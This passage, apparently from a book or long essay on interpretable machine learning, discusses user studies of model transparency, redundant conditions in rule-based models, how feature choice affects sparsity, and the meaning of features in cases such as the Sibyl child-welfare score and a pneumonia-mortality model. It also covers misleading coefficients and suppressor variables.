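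Participants could simulate the visible two-feature model more easily than the hidden eight-feature one, but they followed its predictions no more closely. On average, they would have estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately by copying the model's predictions.

The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people would notice a mistake. Both models add $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms there are, so they overprice an apartment the researchers invented with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. They were also less accurate than people who couldn't see the coefficients when estimating the price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. For that apartment, people who had no model did better than people who had one.

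The visible coefficient gave participants a clue to the mistake, but to use it they had to stop and ask whether a third bathroom is worth $350,000 in a one-bedroom apartment. Simulating the model requires only doing its arithmetic, while finding an error also requires knowledge of apartments and a reason to apply it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran three more experiments to find out why visible coefficients made matters worse.

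- The second experiment divided the prices by ten, in case unfamiliar New York prices had confused people. With 750 new participants, the results were much the same.
- The third had 1,000 participants, who estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they saw any model. People with visible coefficients corrected the mistakes better than in the earlier experiments.
- The fourth warned some participants that an apartment was unusual. Among those who got the warning, the disadvantage of visible coefficients almost disappeared.

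These results suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the strange apartment. The fourth experiment is the stronger evidence because it included people both with and without a warning. A lender could use both remedies by asking loan officers for their own judgement first and flagging applicants unlike those in the training data. However, the participants weren't property professionals, and an estate agent might have noticed the three bathrooms without help.

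Lage and colleagues cite a study of software that advises doctors, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance. Short or missing explanations prevented the over-reliance but reduced trust.

### Conditions that a reason doesn't need

A reader can follow a model correctly and still come away with a reason that contains irrelevant conditions. Joao Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev and Yacine Izza object to calling rule-based models interpretable partly for this reason. Their objection is logical, and it applies even to very short models:

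```
IF A         THEN yes
ELSE IF B    THEN yes
ELSE         no
```

Suppose the first two lines of a rule list are "if A, then yes" and "else if B, then yes". When A is false and B is true, the second line decides the case. B is enough on its own, because the answer would still have been yes if A had been true, but the reason read directly off the list is "not A and B".

The lender's first rule list has the same fault. An applicant with high debt, a new job and no missed payment is refused at the third line. The full reason is "no missed payment, high debt and a new job", which sounds as if her good payment record counted against her. High debt and a new job are enough for a refusal whether or not she has missed a payment.

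Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, use a strict definition of a sufficient reason. A set of facts about an applicant explains her prediction if it passes this test:

```
For every possible applicant who shares these facts,
the model makes the same prediction.
```

An explanation that passes the test is abductive if removing any one of its facts would make it fail. For the refused applicant, "high debt and a new job" is an abductive explanation. Adding "no missed payment" gives a set that still passes the test but isn't minimal.

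People usually explain a decision tree's prediction by the path of answers that leads to it. Izza and colleagues prove that such a path can be longer than a minimal explanation by any amount, even in the smallest tree that computes a given function. They also report redundant conditions in textbook trees and in trees from algorithms that search for the best sparse tree. They conclude that if an interpretable model is one that gives short explanations, decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable. They also worry that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

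*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025), which Marques-Silva co-wrote, measured how common the problem is in models from widely used tools. For each test in a rule, a SAT solver checked whether removing it would change any of the model's predictions. The table reports tests that are unnecessary because other rules for the same class already cover the cases that removing the test would add, as in the example with A and B. It leaves out models whose analysis took more than an hour.

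| Models | Number analysed | Number with an unnecessary test | Average share of unnecessary tests in those models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification trees from scikit-learn, a popular Python library | 175 | 175 | 33% |
| Optimal classification trees from Interpretable AI, a commercial tool | 177 | 135 | 10% |
| Decision sets from Orange, a data-mining toolkit | 115 | 13 | under 1% |
| Rule sets from Boomer, a library that combines many rules | 164 | 20 | under 1% |

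Optimising the tree reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Decision sets rarely have it, probably because their rules don't inherit conditions from one another. Some tests were unnecessary simply because another test in the same rule implied them. For example, "age over 10" adds nothing if the rule also requires a salary and only adults have one. This was also common in trees and rare in decision sets.

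The analysis left out rule lists because its authors consider them intrinsically hard to explain. A rule list is a one-sided tree, so it also includes unnecessary conditions whenever an earlier line predicts the same outcome as the line that decides the case. In the CORELS list for predicting new criminal charges, all three rules predict a charge, so a prediction of a charge can be explained without saying that the earlier rules did not apply. The rule length that Lakkaraju and colleagues report for lists counts the tests in all earlier lines, including those that a description of the class could leave out.

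A reason with unnecessary conditions is still correct, because anyone who meets all of its conditions gets the same prediction, whereas a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. The unnecessary conditions can also be removed.

For a rule list, a reader can do much of the shortening by hand. She keeps the conditions of the line that decided the case and adds a "not" only for earlier lines that predict something else. She can ignore earlier lines with the same prediction, because the outcome wouldn't change if one of them applied. In the CORELS list for police searches, explaining a weapon prediction from the Manhattan line takes only one of the three possible negations, "not in public housing", because the earlier lines for suspicious objects and the transit system also predict a weapon. The shorter reason omits some steps of the computation but tells the person affected what she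 needs to know.

This shortcut doesn't always produce a minimal reason. For trees, Izza and colleagues give algorithms that find one in negligible time. The algorithms can also find the smallest changes that would lead to a different prediction, so software could answer the counterfactual questions that people found hardest in Lage and colleagues' experiments. For rule lists, finding a minimal reason is NP-hard, because it requires ruling out every combination of the remaining features that could lead to another outcome. The 2025 paper argues that people can't be expected to do this. I don't think this is a serious problem for short lists, since a computer can check all of the roughly one million combinations of 20 yes/no features.

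Conflicting rules are a more serious fault than unnecessary conditions. The 2025 paper proves that the features in a decision set's rule are a sufficient reason for its prediction if no rule for another class can apply to the same case. Without that guarantee, the rule may leave out a condition that the prediction depends on. For example, the lender's rule for homeowners doesn't include missed payments, but a missed payment overrides it.

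Among pairs of rules that predict different classes, about 50% in the Orange models and 99% in the Boomer models could apply to the same case. These figures overstate the problem for small decision sets, partly because they count every logically possible combination of feature values, even those no real person has. The Orange models also had 175 rules on average, too many to read, and Boomer's rules overlap by design because it combines their votes. The same analysis found conflicts in 0.25% to 9.4% of pairs of rules that Anchors, a post-hoc method, produces to explain black boxes, depending on the dataset and the black box. An applicant can rely on a single rule as her reason only if the developer has checked it for conflicts or printed the tie-break next to it.

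## What makes a feature meaningful

Even a short, correct reason for a prediction is useless to a reader who doesn't know what its features mean. Sparsity also depends on the features, since a developer can make a sparse model dense by choosing different ones, without changing any of its predictions.

### One score in two sets of features

Suppose a lender knows two numbers about each applicant, the number of late payments (x1) and the number of other loans (x2). Its score is 2·x1, so each late payment adds 2 points and other loans don't count. Now the developer replaces the two columns with these:

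```
z1 = (x1 + x2) / √2
z2 = (x1 - x2) / √2
```

Adding the two lines gives z1 + z2 = √2·x1, so the same score becomes:

```
2·x1  =  √2·z1 + √2·z2  ≈  1.41·z1 + 1.41·z2
```

An applicant with three late payments and one other loan has a z1 of 2.83 and a z2 of 1.41. Her score is 4 + 2 = 6, the same as before, and the two versions agree for every other applicant too. But the score now uses two features instead of one, and neither has a plain name. Other loans also seem to affect the score, until the reader notices that one more loan raises the first contribution by 1 point and lowers the second by 1 point, so the changes cancel out.

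The developer has turned the axes by 45 degrees and flipped one of them. With forty columns, a rotation can spread the single coefficient of 2 over all forty, at about 0.32 each.

The new features complicate rules even more. "At least three late payments" is a single test on x1, but in the new features it becomes z1 + z2 ≥ 4.24. A rule list that tests one feature at a time needs a staircase of many rules to reproduce that slanted boundary.

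Changing the features can also make a model look simpler than it is. The score 1.41·x1 + 1.41·x2 uses two features, but it equals 2·z1, which uses one. A developer could compute a weighted sum of forty columns, call it the "risk index", and present a model with that index as its only feature. The number of features therefore means little unless the reader understands each of them.

### When sparsity saves data

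The choice of features also affects how many past cases a developer needs. In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) compared logistic regression with an L1 penalty and with an L2 penalty, which is based on the sum of the squared coefficients. The L2 penalty is the same for both versions of the lender's score, because 2² = 4 and 1.41² + 1.41² ≈ 4. The L1 penalty is 2 for the version with a single coefficient of 2, and 2.83 for the version with two coefficients of 1.41.

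Logistic regression with an L2 penalty is rotation invariant, which means that rotating the training cases and the new cases in the same way leaves every prediction unchanged. Neural networks trained in the usual way from random starting weights are also rotation invariant, but the lasso and decision trees that test one feature at a time are not.

Ng proved that if a good model with few features exists, the number of training cases needed with an L1 penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. Going from a thousand irrelevant features to a million doubles that logarithm. For any rotation-invariant method, there are problems where the number of cases needed grows at least in proportion to the number of features, even though the outcome depends only on whether a single feature passes a threshold. Roughly speaking, such a method treats all directions in the feature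 space alike and has to find the right one among them, whereas a method with an L1 penalty only has to choose among the given features.

Ng also ran simulations with 100 training cases and up to 1,000 features, of which one was relevant. As he added irrelevant features, the error rate stayed low with the L1 penalty but quickly approached 50% with the L2 penalty, which is no better than guessing.

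One might expect the difference to disappear once there are more cases than features. Warmuth (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, showed that it doesn't if the outcomes are noisy. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, extended this to logistic regression, where yes/no outcomes are noisy by nature. A borrower with a 20% risk either defaults or repays, so the lender's table never contains the 20%. If it did, the developer could recover the true coefficients exactly once she had more cases than features. With only yes/no outcomes, the average loss exceeds the best possible loss by an amount that depends on the method. With d features, s of them relevant, and n cases, it is of the following order:

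```
rotation-invariant method, at least     (d - 1) / n
method tied to the given axes, at most  s * log(d) / n
```

With 1,000 features, 5 relevant ones and 10,000 cases, these expressions are about 0.1 and 0.003, although both leave out constant factors.

Unlike the lasso, the second method writes each coefficient as the product of two numbers, adjusts both in small steps and stops early. Coefficients close to zero then change slowly, so those of irrelevant features hardly grow before training ends. The bound that Ghosh and colleagues derive for this method also contains terms that don't shrink as the number of cases grows, so their proof seems to establish a weaker result than the stated rate. In their simulations, however, the errors of both methods were consistent with the rates above.

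All of these results assume that only a few of the given features matter. If the developer rotates the features first, all d of them may become relevant, and the second expression is then larger than the first. A developer who fits a sparse model is therefore assuming that the outcome depends on a few of the columns in the table, and can sometimes make this more likely by adding a column. If loan default depends mainly on debt minus savings, a column with that difference allows a sparser model, which a loan officer would also find easier to understand.

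Principal component analysis (PCA), a common way of condensing a table, replaces the columns with weighted sums of all of them, chosen to capture as much of the variation between cases as possible. Ng notes that any method becomes rotation invariant if the developer applies PCA first without rescaling the features, so even the lasso loses its advantage.

### What readers need from a feature

This mathematics works the same way whether or not people understand the columns. Research on interpretable models has also paid little attention to what makes a column understandable. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features or something equivalent. Only 30 offered any definition, and seven of those counted a feature as interpretable if people had selected or designed it, or if it resembled such a feature.

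Zytek and colleagues found that definition too weak in their projects with social workers, online teachers, security analysts, heart-surgery clinicians and satellite operators. They divide interpretability into several properties, and a feature can have some of them without the others.

| Property | What it requires | Has the property | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words and codes that the reader knows | "Mother is missing date of birth" | "M_miss_DOB" or "x12" |
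| Human-worded | The wording that the reader would naturally use | "Gender: male" | "Gender is male: TRUE" |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity that the reader can reason about | Age | The logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful, in a narrow sense | A reason to believe that the feature is related to the outcome | Horsepower, for predicting a car's top speed | The car's colour |
| Abstract concept | An expert's formula that combines columns into an idea that the reader already uses | A student's participation in an online course | Hours of video watched |
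| Trackable | A link back to the raw data | Average heart rate, shown with the full recording | Average heart rate alone |
| Simulatable | Enough information to recompute the value | "Total miles travelled per year" | "Yearly miles travelled", which could be an average or a trend |

In ordinary use, a meaningful feature is one whose name, unit and relation to the outcome the reader understands. Zytek and colleagues use the word only for the relation to the outcome. They distinguish meaningful from predictive, which is a statistical property. If the fast cars in a dataset happen to be blue, colour predicts speed in that dataset, but a reader has no reason to expect it to. And a feature that everyone expects to be related to the outcome may not predict it.

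A person can work out the value of a simulatable feature by hand, just as they can work out the prediction of a simulatable model. An applicant who doesn't know the cut-off for "high debt", for example, can't check whether the lender filled in that feature correctly.

Abstract concepts can shorten a model by replacing many columns with one. New named concepts slowed people down in Lage and colleagues' alien experiments, which suggests choosing concepts that readers already use, such as participation for teachers.

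### A child-welfare score that confused its users

American child-protection agencies receive reports of possible abuse, called referrals, and screeners decide which ones to investigate. For *Sibyl* (2021), Zytek, Liu and colleagues worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk score from 1 to 20. The score came from a lasso model trained on 461 features, such as the ages of the child and parents, past referrals and past court cases. A team of screeners usually spent five to ten minutes on a case.

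The researchers showed screeners how much each feature had raised or lowered a score. People had chosen the features by hand and described them in ordinary language. Even so, according to the 2022 paper, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, not from details of the model or the type of explanation.

Some descriptions were awkward, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others were clear but seemed irrelevant, such as whether the family received food aid. One expert objected that having two parents with missing dates of birth appeared to reduce the risk considerably, "which I can't imagine is protective."

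Screeners spend much of their time on a case weighing risk factors against protective factors, so they naturally read each feature's contribution as one or the other. But a missing date of birth may reflect how the county's records are created, which could make it a useful predictor even though it doesn't protect any child. The expert already understood the feature, so better wording wouldn't solve this problem.

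The case is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison of the same model with good and bad features would be. The user studies in *Sibyl* had only 12 non-experts and 13 experts, and the model was far larger than the ones meant to be read in full. A five-feature model has room for fewer odd features, but the lasso selects features by how well they fit the data, so it could still select "missing date of birth" as one of the five.

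### What a developer can undo

Developers often have to change columns before training, because many algorithms accept only numbers or can't handle missing values. Zytek and colleagues illustrate the usual changes with data on patches of forest in Colorado.

| Preparation | Original value | What the model receives | Can the developer undo it for the reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardising | Elevation of 3,179 m | 0.784 | Yes |
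| One-hot encoding | Wilderness area: Rawah | "Area is Rawah: TRUE", and FALSE for the other three areas | Yes |
| Statistical binning | Elevation of 3,179 m | "Medium" | Only the label |
| Imputation | Missing | An estimate, such as the average | No, but she can mark it |
| PCA | All the numerical columns | -1.965 and 2.265 | Only at the expense of sparsity |

Standardising subtracts a column's average and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values vary. The forest values imply an average of about 2,960 m and a standard deviation of 280 m, so 0.784 stands for 2,960 + 0.784 × 280, or about 3,179 m. The developer can convert the model in the same way, so that a coefficient of 0.56 per standard deviation becomes 0.2 per 100 m, and the test "standardised elevation at least 1" becomes "elevation at least 3,240 m". The predictions stay the same because only the units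 have changed, so readers can still see from the converted model itself how it makes them.

The 2016 decision set of Lakkaraju and colleagues contains conditions such as "BMI at least 0.2", "blood pressure at least 0.3" and "doctor visits at least 0.4" alongside "age at least 50". Nobody has a BMI as low as 0.2, so the values must be on some other scale, which the paper doesn't state. Suppose 0 stands for the lowest BMI in the data and 1 for the highest. If the BMIs range from 15 to 65, then 0.2 means 25, the threshold for being overweight. If they range from 12 to 50, it means 19.6, which is a healthy weight. Without the scale, a doctor can't tell whether the BMI condition covers only overweight patients or nearly everyone.

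The students in the user study could do well anyway, because they only had to combine such conditions correctly, not know whom they describe.

Another rule in the same set predicts lung cancer for patients with "Risk-LungCancer = Yes" and a blood pressure of at least 0.3. The first condition is easy to read, but it doesn't show who assessed that risk, or how. A patient who asks for a reason learns mainly that she had already been assessed as at risk.

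One-hot encoding turns a category into a set of yes/no columns. Carrillo, Cantú and colleagues (2021), who built models to estimate household poverty, consider explanations that use such columns useless for people (*Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*). The developer can instead print "area: Rawah" or list the points for each area under one heading. A sparse model may keep only one of the columns. If it keeps only "area is Rawah", it treats the other three areas alike, so an accurate label would be "Rawah or elsewhere".

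A rule that tests a logarithm is easy to restate in the original units. If it tests whether the natural logarithm of income is at least 10.3, the developer can print "income at least $29,700". If a weighted sum uses the logarithm of income, the points added by an extra dollar vary with income, but the developer can still report the fixed number of points that each doubling of income adds.

Binning discards information, so the developer can't fully reverse it. In the forest data, the "medium" band runs from 2,525 m to 3,192 m because the bands have equal widths. Printing those limits is better than printing "medium", but the model still treats patches at 2,530 m and 3,190 m alike. Zytek and colleagues recommend cutting at boundaries that matter in the real world, such as the one between the foothills and the subalpine zone. In the child-welfare project, screeners often relied on age groups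 based on child development, such as infants, toddlers and teenagers. The developer has to choose these boundaries before training, because renaming the medium band "subalpine" afterwards would make readers think that the model used the ecological boundary when it doesn't.

An imputed value has no original to restore. Suppose an applicant leaves her income blank, the lender's software fills in $30,000, and she loses points for an income below $35,000. The lender's reason would be based on an income that nobody reported. Marking the value as an estimate at least lets her correct it. Displays that didn't distinguish estimated readings from real ones confused the satellite operators, who asked for such marks. A developer could instead add a yes/no feature for "income missing", but this can lead to conditions as puzzling as the one about the parents' missing dates of birth.

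PCA brings back the problem of rotation. The developer can convert a weighted sum of components exactly into a weighted sum of the original columns, but she usually loses sparsity when she recovers the column names. Just as 2·z1 became 1.41·x1 + 1.41·x2, a model with one component usually becomes a model with every original column. A rule that tests a component usually has no short equivalent in the original columns.

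Zytek and colleagues also suggest combining closely related features when readers have too much to look at, for example by showing the total number of referrals instead of separate counts for physical, sexual and emotional abuse. The combined display matches the model exactly only if the model gives all three counts the same weight. If one kind of referral counts 2 points and the others 1, a total of three referrals could add anything from 3 to 6 points, and the display is a post-hoc explanation that simplifies the model. The developer can avoid this by training the model on the total instead of the separate counts. Zytek and colleagues warn that developers can also use such groupings to deceive readers deliberately. A developer whose model raises the predicted risk for Black defendants could hide race inside a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors".

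Software can handle many of these conversions. *Pyreal* (2023) describes a tool that presents explanations in readable features, and its user studies suggest that people find these explanations more useful and less confusing. The studies measured people's opinions of the explanations, which may not reflect how well people make decisions with them. The developers leave to future work a formal check that the converted explanations still match the model.

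### Clear names for the wrong thing

A feature that is easy to read can still mislead, because its name may not match what it measures. Measurement validity is the degree to which the two match, and it matters for the outcome as well as the features.

In the 2016 decision-set paper, for example, Lakkaraju and colleagues define "no risk" in their bail data as appearing in court and not being arrested while on bail, but they describe two of the other outcomes as committing a crime. A defendant who commits a crime and is never caught can fit the definition of "no risk", and an arrest doesn't prove that the person committed a crime. A reader who sees a rule ending in "violent crime" will probably not think of either possibility.

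A made-up example shows how this can distort a model. In each of two districts, 300 of 1,000 released defendants commit a new crime. The police arrest 60% of these people in the first district and 30% in the second.

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who commit a crime | 300 | 300 |
| Defendants arrested for it | 180 | 90 |
| Risk of crime | 30% | 30% |
| Risk that a model learns from arrests | 18% | 9% |

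A model trained on arrests rates defendants in the first district twice as dangerous. It predicts arrests correctly, and the test data can't reveal the mistake because they also record arrests. A high AUC or a certificate of optimality wouldn't reveal it either. With a readable model, someone who knows how the police work can see the district among the features and question it. She has less reason to question it if the arrests are labeled "crime".

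The child-welfare score has a similar problem. Screeners see a "risk" from 1 to 20, but the model predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. Removal depends on what the authorities find out and how they respond, as well as on what happens to the child. *Sibyl* reports that American agencies received 4.3 million referrals in 2018 and investigated 56% of them. Abuse in the remaining cases can easily go unrecorded unless someone refers the family again. The score therefore doesn't directly estimate abuse, although the word "risk" suggests that it does. Zytek and colleagues list outcomes whose meaning is unclear and outcomes that are irrelevant to the decision among the reasons people struggle to use predictions.

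Indirect measures are less dangerous when they are used only as features. Many developing countries lack reliable income data, so their welfare programmes use models to estimate poverty from a household's education, possessions and services. Carrillo and colleagues explain that developers train these models on large surveys that also record income. If owning a refrigerator is a poor sign of income, the survey data will show it. They cite estimates that such targeting systems in Latin America and elsewhere wrongly exclude or include more than 25% of households. People can measure that error only because somebody collected income data, whereas a court with only arrest records can't calculate the equivalent error for crime.

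The same feature can also measure different things in training and in use. Carrillo and colleagues note that applicants for benefits have a strong incentive to understate their income, so "reported income" on an application may not mean what it meant in the survey. A lender that asks applicants about their other debts has the same problem.

Developers can easily avoid some of the confusion by labeling the outcome as what the data contain, such as "arrested again within two years" or "removed from home within two years". The model would be no better at predicting crime or abuse, but its readers would know that it wasn't trained to predict them.

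### Does meaning depend on the reader?

One objection is that no feature is meaningful in itself. The logarithm of humidity may be meaningful to a meteorologist, as the EEG patterns in the 2HELPS2B score are to a specialist. If meaning depends on the reader in this way, it seems wrong to call any model inherently interpretable.

The objection is right about several of the properties. Zytek and colleagues say that whether a feature is understandable depends on the user's expertise. They distinguish developers and theorists, who want to understand the model, from the people who make decisions with it and the people it affects, who often have no training in machine learning. The people it affects often also lack expertise in the field where the model is used. A model may therefore need a second set of descriptions for them, which is harmless as long as both sets refer to the same features and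 cut-offs.

Some problems with features affect every reader, including experts. A cardiologist can't interpret "blood pressure at least 0.3" without the scale, and nobody can interpret "x12" without a definition. Whether an arrest record measures crime depends on policing, regardless of who reads the model. A developer can therefore fix missing units, undefined codes and inaccurate labels before knowing who the readers will be.

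Experts can also be harder to satisfy than lay readers. The six clinicians in the surgery project, who had a mean of 17.5 years of experience, found some averages less informative than the original recordings. The security analysts preferred raw network logs to features such as the number of failed requests, because they had to check which addresses a suspicious computer had tried to reach. Both groups needed a link to the data more than a simpler name. Objecting to the missing dates of birth likewise required knowledge of child welfare.

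Readers' expectations can be wrong, however, so a developer shouldn't automatically delete every feature that surprises them. Zytek and colleagues warn that using only features people already consider meaningful would prevent a model from revealing unexpected patterns, some of which might be scientifically valuable. They suggest that the screeners valued meaningful features because they trusted their existing way of deciding and wanted the model to show what they had missed. Researchers who want to learn something new from a model may be content with features they merely understand.

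Little is known about how often developers misjudge their readers. Of the 106 papers in the review, only one measured the interpretability of features in a user study. In that study, 35 online workers were given the definition and formula of each feature and asked to calculate its value for new data. This tests whether a feature is simulatable, but a screener could easily calculate the number of missing birth dates without knowing why it should lower a child's risk.

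## What coefficients and rules do not tell the reader

A reader can understand every feature in a model and still draw false conclusions from its coefficients or rules. A coefficient depends on which other features are in the model and can change sign when the developer adds or removes one.

Lipton gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. Suppose doctors vaccinate 800 of 1,000 vulnerable people but only 200 of 1,000 others, and the vaccine halves everyone's risk. Without those features, the coefficient could still be positive, because most of the vaccinated people are vulnerable.

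| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people who caught flu | 96 of 800 (12%) | 48 of 200 (24%) |
| Others who caught flu | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone who caught flu | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

If vaccination is the only feature, its coefficient is about +0.25, because vaccinated people caught flu more often. If the model also has a feature for being vulnerable, the coefficient for vaccination is about -0.8. The first model still gives the right risk for someone when we know only that she is vaccinated. But the vaccine halves her risk, so if she read the first model's coefficient as the vaccine's effect, she would wrongly turn it down.

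Rules have the same problem. A rule list for these people might look like this:

```
IF vulnerable AND NOT vaccinated    THEN risk of flu 24%
ELSE IF vaccinated                  THEN risk of flu 10%
ELSE                                risk of flu 4%
```

Every percentage is correct, but the last two lines make the vaccine look harmful. The first line already covers unvaccinated people who are vulnerable, so the last two compare vaccinated people, most of whom are vulnerable, with unvaccinated people who aren't.

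Sparse models leave out most of the available features by design. Any omitted feature that is correlated with the remaining ones can affect their coefficients.

### Features that only cancel noise

A feature that is unrelated to the outcome can still get a large coefficient. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable, and *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains how it arises in brain recordings. Suppose a model has to tell two mental tasks apart using recordings from two electrodes. The first recording, x1, contains a brain signal that differs between the tasks, plus much stronger noise from the heartbeat. The second, x2, contains only the same heartbeat noise.

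| Task | Signal | Noise | x1 | x2 | x1 - x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| A | 1 | -3 | -2 | -3 | 1 |
| B | -1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | -1 |
| B | -1 | -3 | -4 | -3 | -1 |

The second electrode, x2, has the same values for both tasks, so it has an AUC of 50% on its own. The first, x1, has an AUC of 75% because the heartbeat hides part of the signal. The score x1 - x2 removes the heartbeat and separates the tasks perfectly. Its coefficients, 1 and -1, are equally large, although x2 alone cannot distinguish the tasks.

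Haufe and colleagues also simulated a case in which x2 had a correlation of only 0.04 with the class. The best classifier still gave x2 twice the weight of x1, which raised the correlation between score and class from 0.83 to 0.92. Part of that weight reflects the features' units, but if both features were rescaled to the same spread, x2 would still have more than 40% of the weight of x1. In another of their examples, a classifier that compares brain activity before and after a stimulus may give a large weight to the activity before the stimulus, when the brain can't yet have responded.

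The same thing can happen with features that any loan officer understands. Suppose default depends on people's non-mortgage debt but not on the size of their mortgage. If the lender's table contains only total debt and mortgage debt, the best score adds points for total debt and subtracts them for mortgage debt. A loan officer might conclude that a large mortgage makes people more likely to repay. The coefficient accurately describes the calculation, since a larger mortgage with the same total debt lowers the score, but it doesn't describe how mortgages affect repayment. The developer can avoid the confusion by replacing both columns with one for non-mortgage debt.

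Sparsity doesn't reliably remove suppressors. Dropping x2 from the table above would reduce the AUC from 100% to 75%, so only a strong penalty would remove it. Haufe and colleagues fitted three models to simulated recordings and measured how closely the coefficients matched the true locations of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 with no penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. All three models gave large weights to an area without any signal.

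Their remedy is to compute a second number for each feature:

```
pattern value = covariance(feature, score) / variance(score)
```

For the two electrodes, this gives 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. In the simulation, the pattern values had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the truth. The coefficients would mislead a surgeon deciding where to cut. But pattern values can't replace coefficients, because they show which features vary with the score, not how the model computes it. In the flu model with both features, vaccination would have a positive pattern value because most vaccinated people are vulnerable, even though its coefficient is negative. That pattern value would mislead a patient deciding whether to get vaccinated.

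### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project at several institutions that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A rule-based model trained on one of the project's datasets contained the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

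Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia. But when the researchers asked them about the rule, the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS talk abstract by a member of the project. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and people with asthma probably notice breathing problems and seek help sooner. As a result, fewer of them died.

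Suppose 11% of patients without asthma die under normal care. Among asthmatic patients, 5% die with intensive care and 20% would die under normal care. If all asthmatic patients in the records got intensive care, logistic regression gives asthma a coefficient of about -0.85. If everyone had received normal care, the coefficient would be about +0.7.

The coefficient of -0.85 correctly predicts who dies as long as hospitals keep treating asthmatic patients the same way. It combines the effect of asthma with the effect of the treatment, so it is not the causal effect of asthma. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, asthmatic patients would lose the care that had kept their risk low. Test data wouldn't reveal the danger, since the asthmatic patients in them also got intensive care. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the same kind of model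 good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

In the flu example, adding the missing feature corrected the sign. Adding a column for intensive care wouldn't solve this problem, because the model has to make its prediction before doctors choose the treatment.

The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They knew how to correct the asthma problem in a network, for example by removing the feature and retraining, but they were worried about similar patterns they couldn't see. If pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment, a network might rate them as low-risk and recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the coefficient and change it to zero or a positive number.

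Such a repair requires knowledge that isn't in the data. With a coefficient of zero, the model would give asthmatic patients in the made-up example a risk of 11%, which is still too low. The right figure is 20%, but nobody could learn that from the records. The repaired model would also probably do worse on the test data, where the asthma pattern helps predict deaths.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on 4,352 others. It also sums contributions, but it uses curves instead of single coefficients for numerical features such as age, and it includes some pairs of features. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too got earlier and more aggressive care. Researchers on the original project hadn't recognised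 these last two patterns, even though they had readable models. A readable model makes such patterns visible, but someone still has to look for them and know enough medicine to question them, much as participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study had to question the value of a third bathroom.

The curves also showed how the hospitals had recorded their data. The heart rate was 0 for 91% of patients, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. A slight jump in risk at age 67 remains unexplained. It might be due to retirement and changes in health insurance, but Caruana and colleagues can't yet rule out chance or correlations with other features.

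### When two features are almost interchangeable

A few cases in the training data can change which features a sparse model uses. Suppose the lender's table of 1,000 borrowers has a new column, "charged a late fee", which nearly duplicates "missed a payment". Each feature applies to 200 borrowers, and 190 borrowers have both. As before, 96 borrowers defaulted and the L1 penalty has a lambda of 0.01.

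| Feature | Defaults among the 200 with it | Coefficient in the lasso model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 40 | 0.67 |
| Charged a late fee | 39 | 0 |

With a coefficient of 0.67 for missed payments, the model predicts 29.3 defaults among borrowers with a late fee, but 39 occurred. The shortfall of 9.7 gives a slope of 0.0097, just below the penalty weight of 0.01, so the lasso drops the late fee. If two more borrowers with only a late fee had defaulted, instead of two with neither feature, the lasso would have kept the late fee and dropped missed payments. Changing who accounts for two of the 96 defaults would therefore change the reason the lender gives the 190 people with both features, and the prediction for the 20 people with only one.

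If the two columns were identical, the lasso wouldn't have a unique solution, because any split of the 0.67 between them would give the same loss and penalty.

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, found such substitutions in real data by training a rule-based model on different parts of a breast cancer dataset. One rule used the largest radius of the cell nuclei where another used the largest perimeter. Of the patients covered by at least one of the rules, 98.4% were covered by both. This substitution came from a step that filters out redundant features before training, not from the lasso. It is fairly harmless, because a doctor would understand both rules as describing the size of the nuclei. The harder cases are equally accurate models whose reasons differ in substance.

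### Counting the good models

The Rashomon set of a family of models contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin, epsilon, of the best:

```
error of the model  <=  error of the best model + epsilon
```

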